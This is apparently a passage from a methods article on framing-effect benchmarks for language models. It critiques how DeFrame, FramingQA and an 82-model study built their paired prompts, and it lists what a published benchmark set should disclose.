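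The study collected 3,280 responses from 82 models, all to one pair of texts. More responses would make the result for that pair more precise but wouldn't show whether other wordings have the same effect. Even for this pair, the shift ranged from 10 percentage points for DeepSeek's models to 100 for Mistral's. The study also had no paraphrase control to show how much the results would change if either scenario were reworded within its frame.

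A better pair would start both prompts with "Every person must choose A or B, and everyone who chooses A survives." The second sentence would then carry the frame:

- "Those who choose B survive if at least half of people choose B, and only then."
- "Those who choose B die if fewer than half of people choose B, and only then."

These sentences are equivalent as long as everyone either survives or dies. They also deal with ties and apply the same rules to everyone. If this pair produced a much smaller shift, the missing information would probably explain the difference.

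### DeFrame and FramingQA

*DeFrame* used models to reverse the framing of existing fairness tests, and the researchers manually checked the results for at least one of them. That test consisted of yes-or-no decisions, and the model changed only the final question, leaving the description of the person alone. For example, "Should the claim be approved?" became "should the claim be rejected?" This is a good way to limit accidental changes, but the two questions are exact opposites only if the insurer cannot pay part of the claim or ask for more evidence. The researchers also found that 270 of the 9,450 original questions were already negative, although the benchmark had treated them as positive.

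The pairs from another test are much less alike. "Why are males always so logical?" became "Why are females always so emotional?", which changes both the group and the trait. A person could believe either stereotype without the other, so a difference in the responses might reflect the change in content. The researchers compared a model judge with human labels on 500 responses and found 97.8% agreement, but the judge assessed whether the responses were harmful, not whether the prompts were equivalent.

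In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave specialists more control over building the FramingQA set. Experts in law, medicine, finance and robotics set all the correct answers and wrote down their reasons. A model then drafted different phrasings, which the experts accepted or rejected. The medical and financial questions each had only one annotator, so agreement between reviewers could not be measured in those fields.

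FramingQA has at least 54 yes-or-no variants for each case. They are different questions about the same evidence, such as whether a legal problem concerns courts or consumer rights. Under the strictest score, a model gets credit for a case only if it answers every variant correctly, so even rare faults in the variants can lower the score substantially. If each of 54 variants had an independent 1% chance of a fault, only 0.99⁵⁴, or 58%, of cases would be free of faults, and a perfect model could fail up to 42% of cases. This kind of score therefore needs a much lower fault rate than an average does.

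### What a published set should disclose

- Every pair in full, with its fact record and background assumptions
- Who or what wrote the answers, including model versions, prompts and templates
- The number of pairs that the builder corrected or dropped at each step, with the reasons
- The reviewers' instructions, what they could see, and the counts of their original verdicts alongside kappa
- The disputed pairs, and the main result with and without them
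- The share of deliberately faulty pairs that the reviewers caught, and an estimate of the faults that remain
- The number of faults that favoured each frame
- Average length, number format and use of negation in each frame
- The results of the tone check and of its comparison with human labels
- The results for paraphrase controls, repeated ratings and both presentation orders
- The number of pairs tested for leaks, how the builder chose them, and the size of any leak with its confidence interval
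- The number of independent scenarios and templates, as well as the total number of ratings
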